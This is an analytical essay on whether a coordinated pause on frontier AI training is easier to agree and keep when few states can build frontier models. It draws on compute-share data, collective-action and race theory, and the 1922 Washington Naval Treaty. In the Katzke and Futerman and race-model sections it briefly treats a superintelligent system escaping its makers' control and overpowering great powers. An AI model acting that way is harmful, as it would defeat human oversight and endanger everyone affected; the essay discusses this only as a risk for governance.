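# How the number of states able to build frontier AI affects whether a pause can be agreed and kept

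## What a coordinated pause needs, and which states could break one

A coordinated pause on frontier AI (models at the level of the best current ones) is an agreement by several governments to stop or cap the training of more capable models, either for a set period or until they decide otherwise. No such agreement is in force. Proposals for one multiplied during 2026, and a recurring claim in discussions of them is that a pause, or any binding safety regime, is easier to reach and keep while only a few governments hold the chips needed for frontier training. If the claim is right, governments that want the option of a pause have reason to limit who gets the chips and to negotiate soon. If it is wrong, or holds only under conditions that AI does not meet, both policies could require large sacrifices and achieve little.

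### What frontier training takes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, software works through trillions of words, measures how far the model's predictions miss, and slightly adjusts the weights to shrink the error. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so to finish within months, companies have to split the work across many specialised chips, which fill data centres and run as one cluster, constantly exchanging results over fast links.

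Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the price of these chips at tens of thousands of dollars each in its *Topic Overview* (2026). In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo hosted at Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. They projected that the cluster used for it would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. At those prices, a leading 2026 cluster would hold on the order of a hundred thousand chips.

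Matching an existing AI capability is much cheaper than reaching it first. Better algorithms halve the computing power ("compute") needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A pause holds the frontier at a fixed level, so this trend would make the frontier cheaper to reach and the pause harder to keep. At that rate, a training run that costs $1.1 billion today would cost about $140 million after two years and $17 million after four, if research into better methods continued.

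A pause would stop the large training runs that produce more capable models, but people could keep using existing ones. It is harder to decide whether research should also stop, because existing models now do much of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code its engineers merged as of May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). If only training runs were banned, existing models could keep helping to design their successors. Partly for this reason, many people now speak of "pacing" instead. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability.

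### Why stopping alone buys little

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that gathered 1,386 signatures. It asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. It said every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added in a comment, "This works only if it is done internationally." OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

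The signatories asked for the means to slow down later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause." Their reasoning fits the "prisoner's dilemma" in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each lab may prefer that everyone slow down, but it falls behind if it slows down alone.

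Four months later, Anthropic did delay one training run unilaterally. Amodei disclosed the decision on November 30, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where U.S. companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

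The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic delaying one training run, and got a median postponement of dangerous capabilities of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers kept working with the models they had, so the estimate doesn't measure how fast rivals would overtake a lab that stopped. In the same forecasting model, a rule that restricts the research itself causes a longer delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months.

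A lab that halted everything would gain more than three days, but not much more than its lead over the next lab, which Amodei puts at a few months.

The same ceiling applies to a country. Amodei estimates that the best U.S. models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap has sometimes been shorter. Egan recalls that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. Test scores have also converged. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the difference between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. For a pause, the lead in months matters more than the difference in scores, because it roughly indicates the catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the level at which a paused leader stopped.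 If the United States paused alone, China would draw level in perhaps a year, and possibly much sooner.

Lifland and Amodei draw different conclusions from that. Lifland argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, that the American lead is much shorter than that, and that a deal with China is therefore probably necessary. Amodei assumes a similar lead but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yet Anthropic had itself floated a coordinated pause in June 2026, on the condition that well-resourced labs in several countries stop together. Fudan University analysts took this to mean that both the United States and China would have to take part. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports another condition, that the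 labs have a credible way to show that they have slowed. It also reports that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe the call was genuine.

### Which states count

The number of parties a pause would have to cover depends on whether one counts the states that hold chips, the states that make them, the states with frontier developers, or the companies. People arguing about "the number of actors" often shift between these counts.

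A chip-holding state has large numbers of advanced AI chips on its territory or under its legal control, whether or not it makes them. Analysts usually measure holdings in H100 equivalents, which express the performance of different chips in terms of one Nvidia processor (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). The world total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 to reach 17.1 million, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

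The most familiar breakdown of AI compute gives the United States 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Abecassis and colleagues use this breakdown, which comes from Epoch AI data dated May 2025 and covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world's cluster performance. A newer estimate, which tracks chips through customs and production records, finds that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. All other countries together received 18% up to June 2026, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Because the methods differ, the two figures for China don't show that its share fell from 15% to 10%.

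The American share of new deliveries is still rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. 何 adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Its chips are weaker on average, partly because of export controls. Even so, Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the leaders with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

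The AI chips in a country can belong to a foreign company. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. When one of them builds a data center abroad, the US and the host government both have some control over the chips in it. The Gulf is the main region to watch. Egan describes an agreement, announced in May 2025, under which the United Arab Emirates would import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That much compute would make it a chip-holding state even if no one there ever trained a frontier model.

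One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. This makes Taiwan indispensable to the supply chain, though it is not a contender to build frontier AI. According to Stanford HAI, the Chinese firm Huawei accounts for a small but growing share of the world's compute.

Frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which account for nearly all the training compute behind the frontier models in an Epoch AI database charted in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Both states are frontier-capable, meaning their companies or agencies could train a model near the current best within about a year, using chips they hold or can get. No other single state clearly qualifies, though a group of them might. Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized economies probably cannot reach the frontier separately but could do so by pooling their resources. The European Union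 plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A partnership among mid-sized economies would be a third frontier-capable party, made up of many governments.

There are more frontier AI companies than frontier-capable states. The names listed first on *Pacing the Frontier* come from six of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. But a government can bind every company under its jurisdiction with one law, so the number of companies matters less to an agreement between governments than the number of frontier-capable states and, after that, the number of chip-holding states that could join or supply them.

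### The claim about numbers

The claim assumes that training a frontier model takes a great many chips. If two governments have authority over nearly all of them, a pause needs two signatories instead of twenty, and inspectors have fewer territories to enter and fewer sites to watch. There are also fewer states that matter to the pause and could stay out of it (holdouts) or join and then break its terms (defectors). Their number matters because a single state that pushes past the paused frontier (a breakout) could cancel the benefit of the others' restraint.

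An agreement among fewer states needs fewer signatures, though the theory of collective action gives only mixed support to the idea that small groups agree more easily. The claim that fewer states means fewer sites to inspect is weaker. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. A two-state agreement could therefore still leave inspectors with thousands of buildings to rule out. The large size of frontier clusters would help inspectors more than the small number of governments would.

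Sources tend to make only part of the case that a pause is easier when fewer states can build frontier AI. People who want a controlled slowdown in the next few years, and resist a halt lasting decades, argue that an early deal would involve fewer actors and be easier to plan, whereas over thirty years states or companies might pull out. This supports an early pause, but it is equally a reason not to rely on a very long one. Egan argues that governments can control compute far more easily than algorithms or know-how because it is "physical, with a narrow, specialized supply chain." Egan wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies for the sake of American leadership rather than a pause, but the policy would also keep the number of capable states low. Analysts at Fudan University write that nuclear technology needs costly infrastructure "concentrated within a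 limited number of states," whereas thousands of startups, academic laboratories and open-source communities advance AI. They seem to accept that concentration would help and to deny that AI has it.

There are other reasons to doubt that a small number of capable states would make a pause easier. The two states that hold most of the chips are also each other's main rivals, and each may fear the other's cheating more than it would fear cheating by a dozen smaller countries. The official count may also be wrong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. The count may not last either, because the cost of reaching any fixed level is falling. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*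 assumes that China's share of compute, measured by electrical power, will grow from about 11% to around 15% by 2031. Egan warns that heavy use of export restrictions could speed this up by encouraging other countries to build their own supply chains. Even if few governments had signed, inspectors might miss covert training in private data centres. Some of the people who most want a pause also do not want the number of capable states to stay low. Semafor reported that the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China cooperate on a temporary halt to frontier research. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the same plan calls for spreading power across more companies and countries.

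## Why group size matters, and when it does not

The standard argument that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The argument concerns collective goods, which benefit every member of a group, including those who did nothing to provide them. Because each member would rather let the others provide the good, a group can fail to get something that all its members want.

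### Who pays for a shared benefit

Suppose a good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, and one member receives a fraction F of the benefit. That member gains by paying the entire cost whenever F is greater than C/V. If the good is worth 100 and costs 30, a member who gets 40% of the benefit gains 10 after paying for all of it. In a group of ten equal members, each gets only 10, so none would pay the 30 alone.

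Olson used this test to sort groups. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member does, but members are few enough to notice whether the others contribute. Such a group may get the good, but only with some coordination. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices one member's failure to contribute, and it gets nothing unless someone coerces the members or rewards them individually.

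If rivals would soon overtake any state that stopped alone, the states able to train frontier models form what *The Logic of Collective Action* calls an intermediate group. They are neither a privileged group, in which some member gains enough to act alone, nor a latent group, in which no member notices whether another does its part. This is true whether there are five such states or twenty, because each would care a great deal if another kept training. The theory leaves open whether an intermediate group will cooperate. The book's sharpest distinction is between groups whose members notice each other and groups of thousands or millions, so it gives little reason to expect two states to succeed where ten would fail.

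Other parts of the book better support the claim that group size matters. Bargaining and organising get harder as a group grows. Some goods also need everyone's participation. The book's example is a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. One firm outside the deal can expand its sales and take the gains, so each firm can demand most of the profit in return for joining. A pause is partly like this, and every additional state able to build frontier AI is another possible holdout. But the problem can arise with only two states, since either can hold out.

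### The smallest coalition that gains

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how many people must cooperate before they are better off for it, even if everyone else carries on as before. He called this number k.

Suppose that each state that restrains itself gives every state a benefit of 1, at a cost to itself of 3.5. A state that restrains itself alone loses 2.5, and three that do so lose 0.5 each, but four gain 0.5 each. So k, the smallest number of restrained states that each gain, is 4, whether there are five states in the world or fifty. Four states can go ahead even if the others free-ride, so the size of the whole group hardly matters.

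Group size might matter a lot for a pause. If a single racing state can cancel the benefit, restraint is worthwhile only once every frontier-capable state has joined, so k equals the number of frontier-capable states. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for the claim about numbers. It also implies that a state raises k only if it could reach the frontier or supply someone who could.

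Kenneth Oye argued in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (*World Politics*, 1985) that as the number of states grows, they need more information about each other, it becomes more likely that one cannot or will not comply, and cheating becomes harder to punish. If one of two states cheats, the other can stop cooperating and hurt only the cheater, but in a group of twenty, the same response also hurts the eighteen that kept their word. In the same issue, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane wrote in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* that punishment can fail in large groups because members may be unable to identify the cheater, unable to aim their retaliation at it, or unwilling to take on the burden of punishing it.

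These are good reasons to prefer two parties to twenty. But the same articles also stress the "shadow of the future", the weight that states put on later dealings with each other. Reciprocity deters cheating only if states expect to deal with each other again. If a government believes that one successful breakout would settle the contest for good, it has little reason to fear later punishment, however few rivals it has.

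Gan (2026) draws on Axelrod and Keohane in *Agreements Have a Clock* to argue that a pause between the two leading AI powers would have two favourable features, few players and a large shared stake. In Gan's model, having only two players makes cooperation possible, but it is not the only stable outcome. Racing by both countries is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to stop.

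### Treaties that nobody gains by leaving

No world government exists to force states to stay in a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) which coalitions would hold together without one. A coalition is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A simple version of the model has 20 identical countries that can cut pollution. Each unit that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts q units pays q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit. Members of a coalition of k countries take each other's benefit into account, so each cuts k units.

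Without a treaty, each country gets a payoff of 19.5. If all 20 join, each gets 200. But a country that then leaves gets 361.5, because the other 19 go on making large cuts while it makes a small one. Members of any coalition larger than three also gain by leaving. In a coalition of three, each member gets 21.5 and each outsider gets 25.5. A member that left would still get 21.5, so it has no reason to leave. This stable treaty achieves about 3% of the gain possible if all 20 joined.

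Barrett found that larger coalitions can hold under other assumptions, but only when full cooperation would improve little on having no treaty. When the gains from cooperation are large, stable coalitions tend to be small, because each country gains too much by leaving. This is a problem for advocates of a pause, who believe the gains would be enormous. But the finding also suggests that a pause would be easier to keep if few states could build frontier AI. If the world had only three countries, the stable coalition in this example would include all of them.

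Barrett's basic model fits a pause only loosely, for two reasons. First, members in the model have no way to penalise outsiders, such as the trade measures that changed outsiders' incentives under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Second, each country's cuts are useful whatever the others do, so a country that leaves still benefits from the cuts of those that remain. A state that left a pause to race might instead destroy the benefit it hoped to enjoy without contributing.

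### Is a pause only as strong as its weakest member?

Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) defines a weakest-link good as a shared benefit that is only as large as the smallest contribution. His example is a circular island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own plot. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how well everyone is protected.

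Free riding is much less tempting here, because an owner who skimps floods their own land too. Olson quotes a similar point from the philosopher David Hume, that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the whole project ends if he fails to do his part.

Even states that would all prefer to keep a pause may doubt each other. No state has a reason to show more restraint than it expects from the least restrained of the others, and the more states there are, the more likely it is that one will show little. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested this kind of problem in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). People chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and their pay depended on their own choice and on the lowest choice in the group. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there, while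 most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. Unlike governments, the players could not talk, sign agreements or inspect each other, so the experiment shows how doubt grows with group size but not how a negotiated pause would fare.

A pause is partly a weakest-link good. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe everywhere, a single breakout could undo everyone else's restraint. But other states may limit the harm if they detect the breakout within the response window (the time they have to respond before the damage is done), and safety research finished during the pause keeps its value after the pause collapses. The largest difference is that a state that breaks out may hope to dominate its rivals, while a landowner who skimps on the wall saves some work.

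A central disagreement is whether states have that hope. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects others to. They start from the assumptions that motivate people who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, on those assumptions, a rival might attack a state before it finished building superintelligence. They add that a system able to overpower great powers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and that even a controlled system could concentrate enough power to end democracy at home.

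If governments accept this, a pause is much like the sea wall, and their main task is to reassure each other. But a government that believes it can control superintelligence, and fears a rival's victory more than an accident, faces a prisoner's dilemma, because it would rather race even if its rival stopped. Katzke and Futerman reply that the sudden leap in capability needed for decisive advantage also makes loss of control most likely. That is a serious objection to racing, but it deters only governments that believe it, and reducing the number of states would not change what the remaining ones believe.

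### The odds that everyone complies

Suppose a pause holds only if every member complies, and each member complies in a given year with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all n members comply that year is then 0.95ⁿ. The number of pairs that must trust each other is n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n.

| States | Pairs | All comply for a year, if independent | All comply, with a 4% shared shock | Range if any link between states is possible |
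|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0 to 0.95 |

In the independent case, lengthening a pause reduces its chance of holding in the same way as adding members. Two states have a 60% chance of getting through five years, the same as ten states getting through one. Five states have a 28% chance of getting through five years. Keeping the coalition small therefore offers little assurance that a pause will last a decade or more.

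Independence is a poor assumption, however, because states respond to the same events. A cheap new training method might tempt all of them at once, or a failure of the inspection system might remove everyone's fear of detection. The fourth column shows the results if each year has a 4% chance of a shock that makes every state defect. Each state's overall chance of complying is still 95%, and the remaining risk is independent. The chance that all twenty states comply is now 78% instead of 36%. If all the risk came from shared shocks, the chance of full compliance would be 95% for any number of states.

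The last column gives the widest range that the 0.95 figure allows. How the states' decisions are linked hardly matters when there are two states, but it makes almost all the difference when there are twenty, and one can then infer very little from the number of states alone.

Large groups can do worse than the independent figures suggest, because states also watch each other. Suppose a government stays in only if it thinks the chance that all the others will comply is above 50%. It puts that chance at 95% in a group of two, 63% in a group of ten and 38% in a group of twenty. In the group of twenty it therefore leaves, and other governments that reason the same way leave too. Inspections can prevent this if they give each government good reason to expect the others to comply.

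Counting pairs of states exaggerates the work involved. Twenty states that trust a common inspectorate need 20 working relationships with it, rather than 190 with each other. Some pairs are also more difficult than others.

The most questionable assumption is that the compliance probability of 0.95 applies to every state and stays the same as membership changes. Suppose two bitter rivals each comply with probability 0.80, while ten states with less at stake each comply with probability 0.98. The two-state pause survives the year with probability 0.64 and the ten-state pause with probability 0.82. Each rival would need a compliance probability of about 0.90 for the two-state pause to be as likely to survive as the ten-state one. Limiting the number of capable states helps only if it doesn't leave a pair that is much more likely to cheat.

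### When fewer rivals make agreement harder

States may care about how much they gain compared with their rivals as well as how much they gain in total. The political scientist Duncan Snidal found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that such concerns can seriously obstruct cooperation between two states but matter less as the number of states grows.

Worries about relative position do the most harm to a deal when there are only two states. If each government cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all other states, a deal that gives both states 1 leaves each with a score of zero, so neither has a reason to sign. If eight other states stand outside the deal and gain nothing from it, each signatory scores about 0.9. Real governments also care about absolute gains, especially about avoiding disaster, so the two-state case isn't hopeless. But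 a pause between the United States and China would be close to that case.

Snidal had already questioned the idea that cooperation needs one dominant power. *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) argued that a few middling powers can provide a shared good together, and that a dominant state's decline may even help, because the others can no longer leave the work to it. Olson had also warned against looking at size alone. Of two groups the same size, the one whose members have very unequal interests in a shared good, or for which the good is extremely valuable relative to its cost, is more likely to get it. *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond* (Congleton, 2015) adds that politics, technology and culture also affect how many groups in a society are privileged or latent.

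Fewer rivals can also make cheating more rewarding. If only two states can build frontier AI, one that successfully breaks the pause is alone at the frontier until the other catches up. If ten can, several others might resume training within months and shorten its lead. How much this matters depends on how quickly the others could restart and whether the first state to break the pause could stop them.

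A pause between two states also has no other members to put pressure on a defector. If one state breaks the terms, the other can protest, impose penalties or end the pause by resuming training. In a larger coalition, the other members can penalise the defector while keeping their own models at the agreed limit. They may also include states that both rivals want as suppliers or allies. But each of those states may prefer to let another do the punishing, as Axelrod and Keohane warn. Extra members therefore help most when they can withhold something the defector wants and have a reason to do so.

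### Races with more competitors

Game theorists have also studied how the number of competitors affects the danger when there is no agreement. Their models cannot predict whether states would sign a pause, but they help show what states would return to if a pause failed.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

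When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to a rival. The lower safety hurts the team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. As n rises, each team's caution is less likely to matter, so each chooses less of it. With e and μ both at 1, safety is 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five.

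Better information changes the result. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with enmity set to 0.5. A team that drops all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill when μ is 1, but only a fifth of it when μ is 5.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
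| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and sometimes far more. When all capabilities are public, the leading team skimps on safety if the runner-up is close, and adding teams tends to narrow that gap. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

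The bottom row matters for a pause because inspections would show states how capable their rivals are. If the pause then collapsed, they would race with that knowledge, which in the high-skill case is riskier than racing without it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this danger depends on how decisive small advantages are. In its model, the stronger competitor is likely but not certain to win. When luck plays a large enough part, public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge, because a state that is far behind sees little point in cutting corners on safety.

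They solve their model for only two states, but they remark that safety falls as the number of states rises when no state knows its own capability, which matches the earlier result. Another finding suggests why additional competitors could be dangerous even if they lose. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and invests less in safety. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, giving the winner and loser equal weight in the risk of disaster cuts the safety level by 45% wherever states were already taking risks.

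*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose in each period whether to deploy a technology now or wait while they learn to make it safer. When enmity is high and even the less advanced technology works fairly well, a state that is somewhat behind gambles on deploying early, so a tie is safer than a gap between the states. When either enmity or the performance of the less advanced technology is low, the state behind waits, and a gap is safer.

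The paper extends the model to three states and finds the same pattern. Between the extremes, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard. These results only compare different arrangements of three states, so they don't show whether adding a third state makes a two-state race more dangerous. The paper suggests that it probably would when rivals can see each other's progress. Two evenly matched powers may both hold back because each has a good chance of being first to a version that is both safe and effective, and each new competitor lowers that chance.

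## The Washington Naval Treaty: five powers stop building battleships

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty to stop building battleships for ten years. Battleships were then the most expensive weapons and the usual measure of a great power's strength. A second treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. By then Japan had given notice that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed for all five powers.

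### A bargain reached in 86 days

The halt covered capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. After the First World War, the three largest navies planned to build more of them. Japan's parliament had voted for eight of each type, and Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history (Dingman 2010, U.S. Naval Institute). On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships each of the three should scrap or cancel. Delegates signed a treaty 86 days later.

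The treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships and aircraft carriers (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, 1922). The last column of the table, taken from *Naval Treaties* (Krepon, Arms Control Wonk, 2012), includes ships in service, under construction and planned.

| Power | Capital-ship cap (tons) | Aircraft-carrier cap (tons) | Capital-ship tonnage given up |
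|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 771,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 415,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | none at first |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | none at first |

The top three navies gave up about 1.8 million tons, more than the 1.4 million they kept. They scrapped or cancelled 66 ships, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023). Owners had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make a condemned ship unfit for combat, and eighteen months to finish scrapping it. Despite the halt, Britain could build two new capital ships, the United States could finish two, and France and Italy could start replacements from 1927. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

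All three leading governments had reasons at home to stop. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and its newspapers attacked warship building as waste. In Washington, Senator William Borah led a campaign to cut naval spending. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, admitted that Japan had no chance of completing the expansion plan he had designed. Costlow (2022) concludes in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms control typically ratifies decisions governments have already made. I think this understates what the treaty did.

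 Each government wanted to save money, but none wanted to stop while the others kept building.

The United States could also afford a race better than the others. President Warren Harding told a journalist before the conference that if the other powers refused limits, the United States would race them. Britain's chancellor of the exchequer and Katō both thought the Americans would win. If the talks failed, Britain and Japan could therefore expect to spend heavily and still fall behind. A threat like Harding's would be less persuasive between powers that could build equally fast.

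The hardest issue was Japan's share. Japanese strategists had calculated that they needed 70% of an enemy's strength to win in home waters, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019), but Hughes offered 60%. Japan accepted after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without these bases, an American fleet would arrive weakened. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted by Krepon, judged that the treaty secured the home territories of both Japan and the United States, since Japan could hardly invade the eastern Pacific and American operations near Japan became extremely difficult. Geography thus eased the fear of losing ground to a rival, which can block agreements between a few states.

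### Why five signatures were enough

In 1914 eight great powers had strong fleets. By 1921 defeat had removed Germany and Austria-Hungary from the list, and civil war had removed Russia. The Treaty of Versailles also barred Germany from building warships of more than 10,000 tons. The Washington treaty was practical because few naval powers remained, largely as a result of the war.

Most other countries that wanted a battleship had to buy one abroad. Argentina, Brazil and Chile had ordered theirs from American and British yards. The treaty barred shipyards in members' territory from building outsiders any warship that exceeded the treaty's limits, and it barred members from selling or giving warships to foreign navies. The five members could therefore restrain most of the world's navies without those countries having to sign the treaty.

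The treaty had no inspectors. Each member had to tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement capital ship, and give the ship's weight and main dimensions. Battleships were "easy to define and hard to hide," according to the defence website 19FortyFive. A ship's true weight was easier to disguise, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers weighed well over the 10,000 tons allowed. But an overweight cruiser mattered much less than a secret battleship, and no member seems to have built a secret battleship while the treaty was in force.

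AI policy writers disagree about whether this part of the treaty has a modern counterpart. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the treaty a relevant precedent because it set numerical limits on ships that did not yet exist. Finke assumes an AI agreement would cap the computing power used in training, but adds that such a cap would not by itself pause AI, because data and algorithms would keep improving. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which favours talks with China but opposes a formal agreement, argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage." Computing power is the obvious candidate, though it measures an AI system's capabilities less directly than tonnage measured a fleet's.

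### Competition moves into cruisers

Cruisers were smaller, faster warships that protected trade and scouted for the main fleet. The treaty capped each one at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not set how many a navy could build. Britain thought it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. The dispute grew so heated that the negotiators gave up on limiting the number, according to Naval Gazing (2018). A British proposal to ban submarines also failed, with France leading the opposition.

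The major navies soon put money and talent into cruisers. The historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, writes that Japan took the world lead in designing heavy cruisers and intended them as "substitutes" for battleships. Krepon goes too far in calling the ten-year halt a fiction on the grounds that competition had moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. A 10,000-ton cruiser was no match for a battleship, and Dingman reports that historians generally agree the treaties reduced defence spending. Still, the members were negotiating again within five years.

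Britain, Japan and the United States met in Geneva in 1927 and failed to agree, even with only three governments negotiating. France and Italy had declined to come. Britain insisted on its cruisers, Japan wanted a better ratio, and the Americans wanted to extend the battleship ratio to smaller ships. The sharpest public quarrel was between Britain and the United States, neither of which expected to fight the other. Dingman also blames the heads of government, who did not stake their prestige on success the way Harding had in 1921.

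The 1929 stock-market crash gave all three a new reason to save money, and in 1930 they reached a compromise in London. Japan could have 69.75% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed not to complete its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan's heavy-cruiser strength would be as high as 72.2% of America's in 1935. The treaty also extended the halt on new battleships through 1936, according to the text reproduced by NavWeaps.

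France and Italy signed parts of the London treaty but did not accept its cruiser limits. The other three powers included an "escalator" clause that let any of them exceed its limits if a country outside those limits built enough ships to threaten its security.

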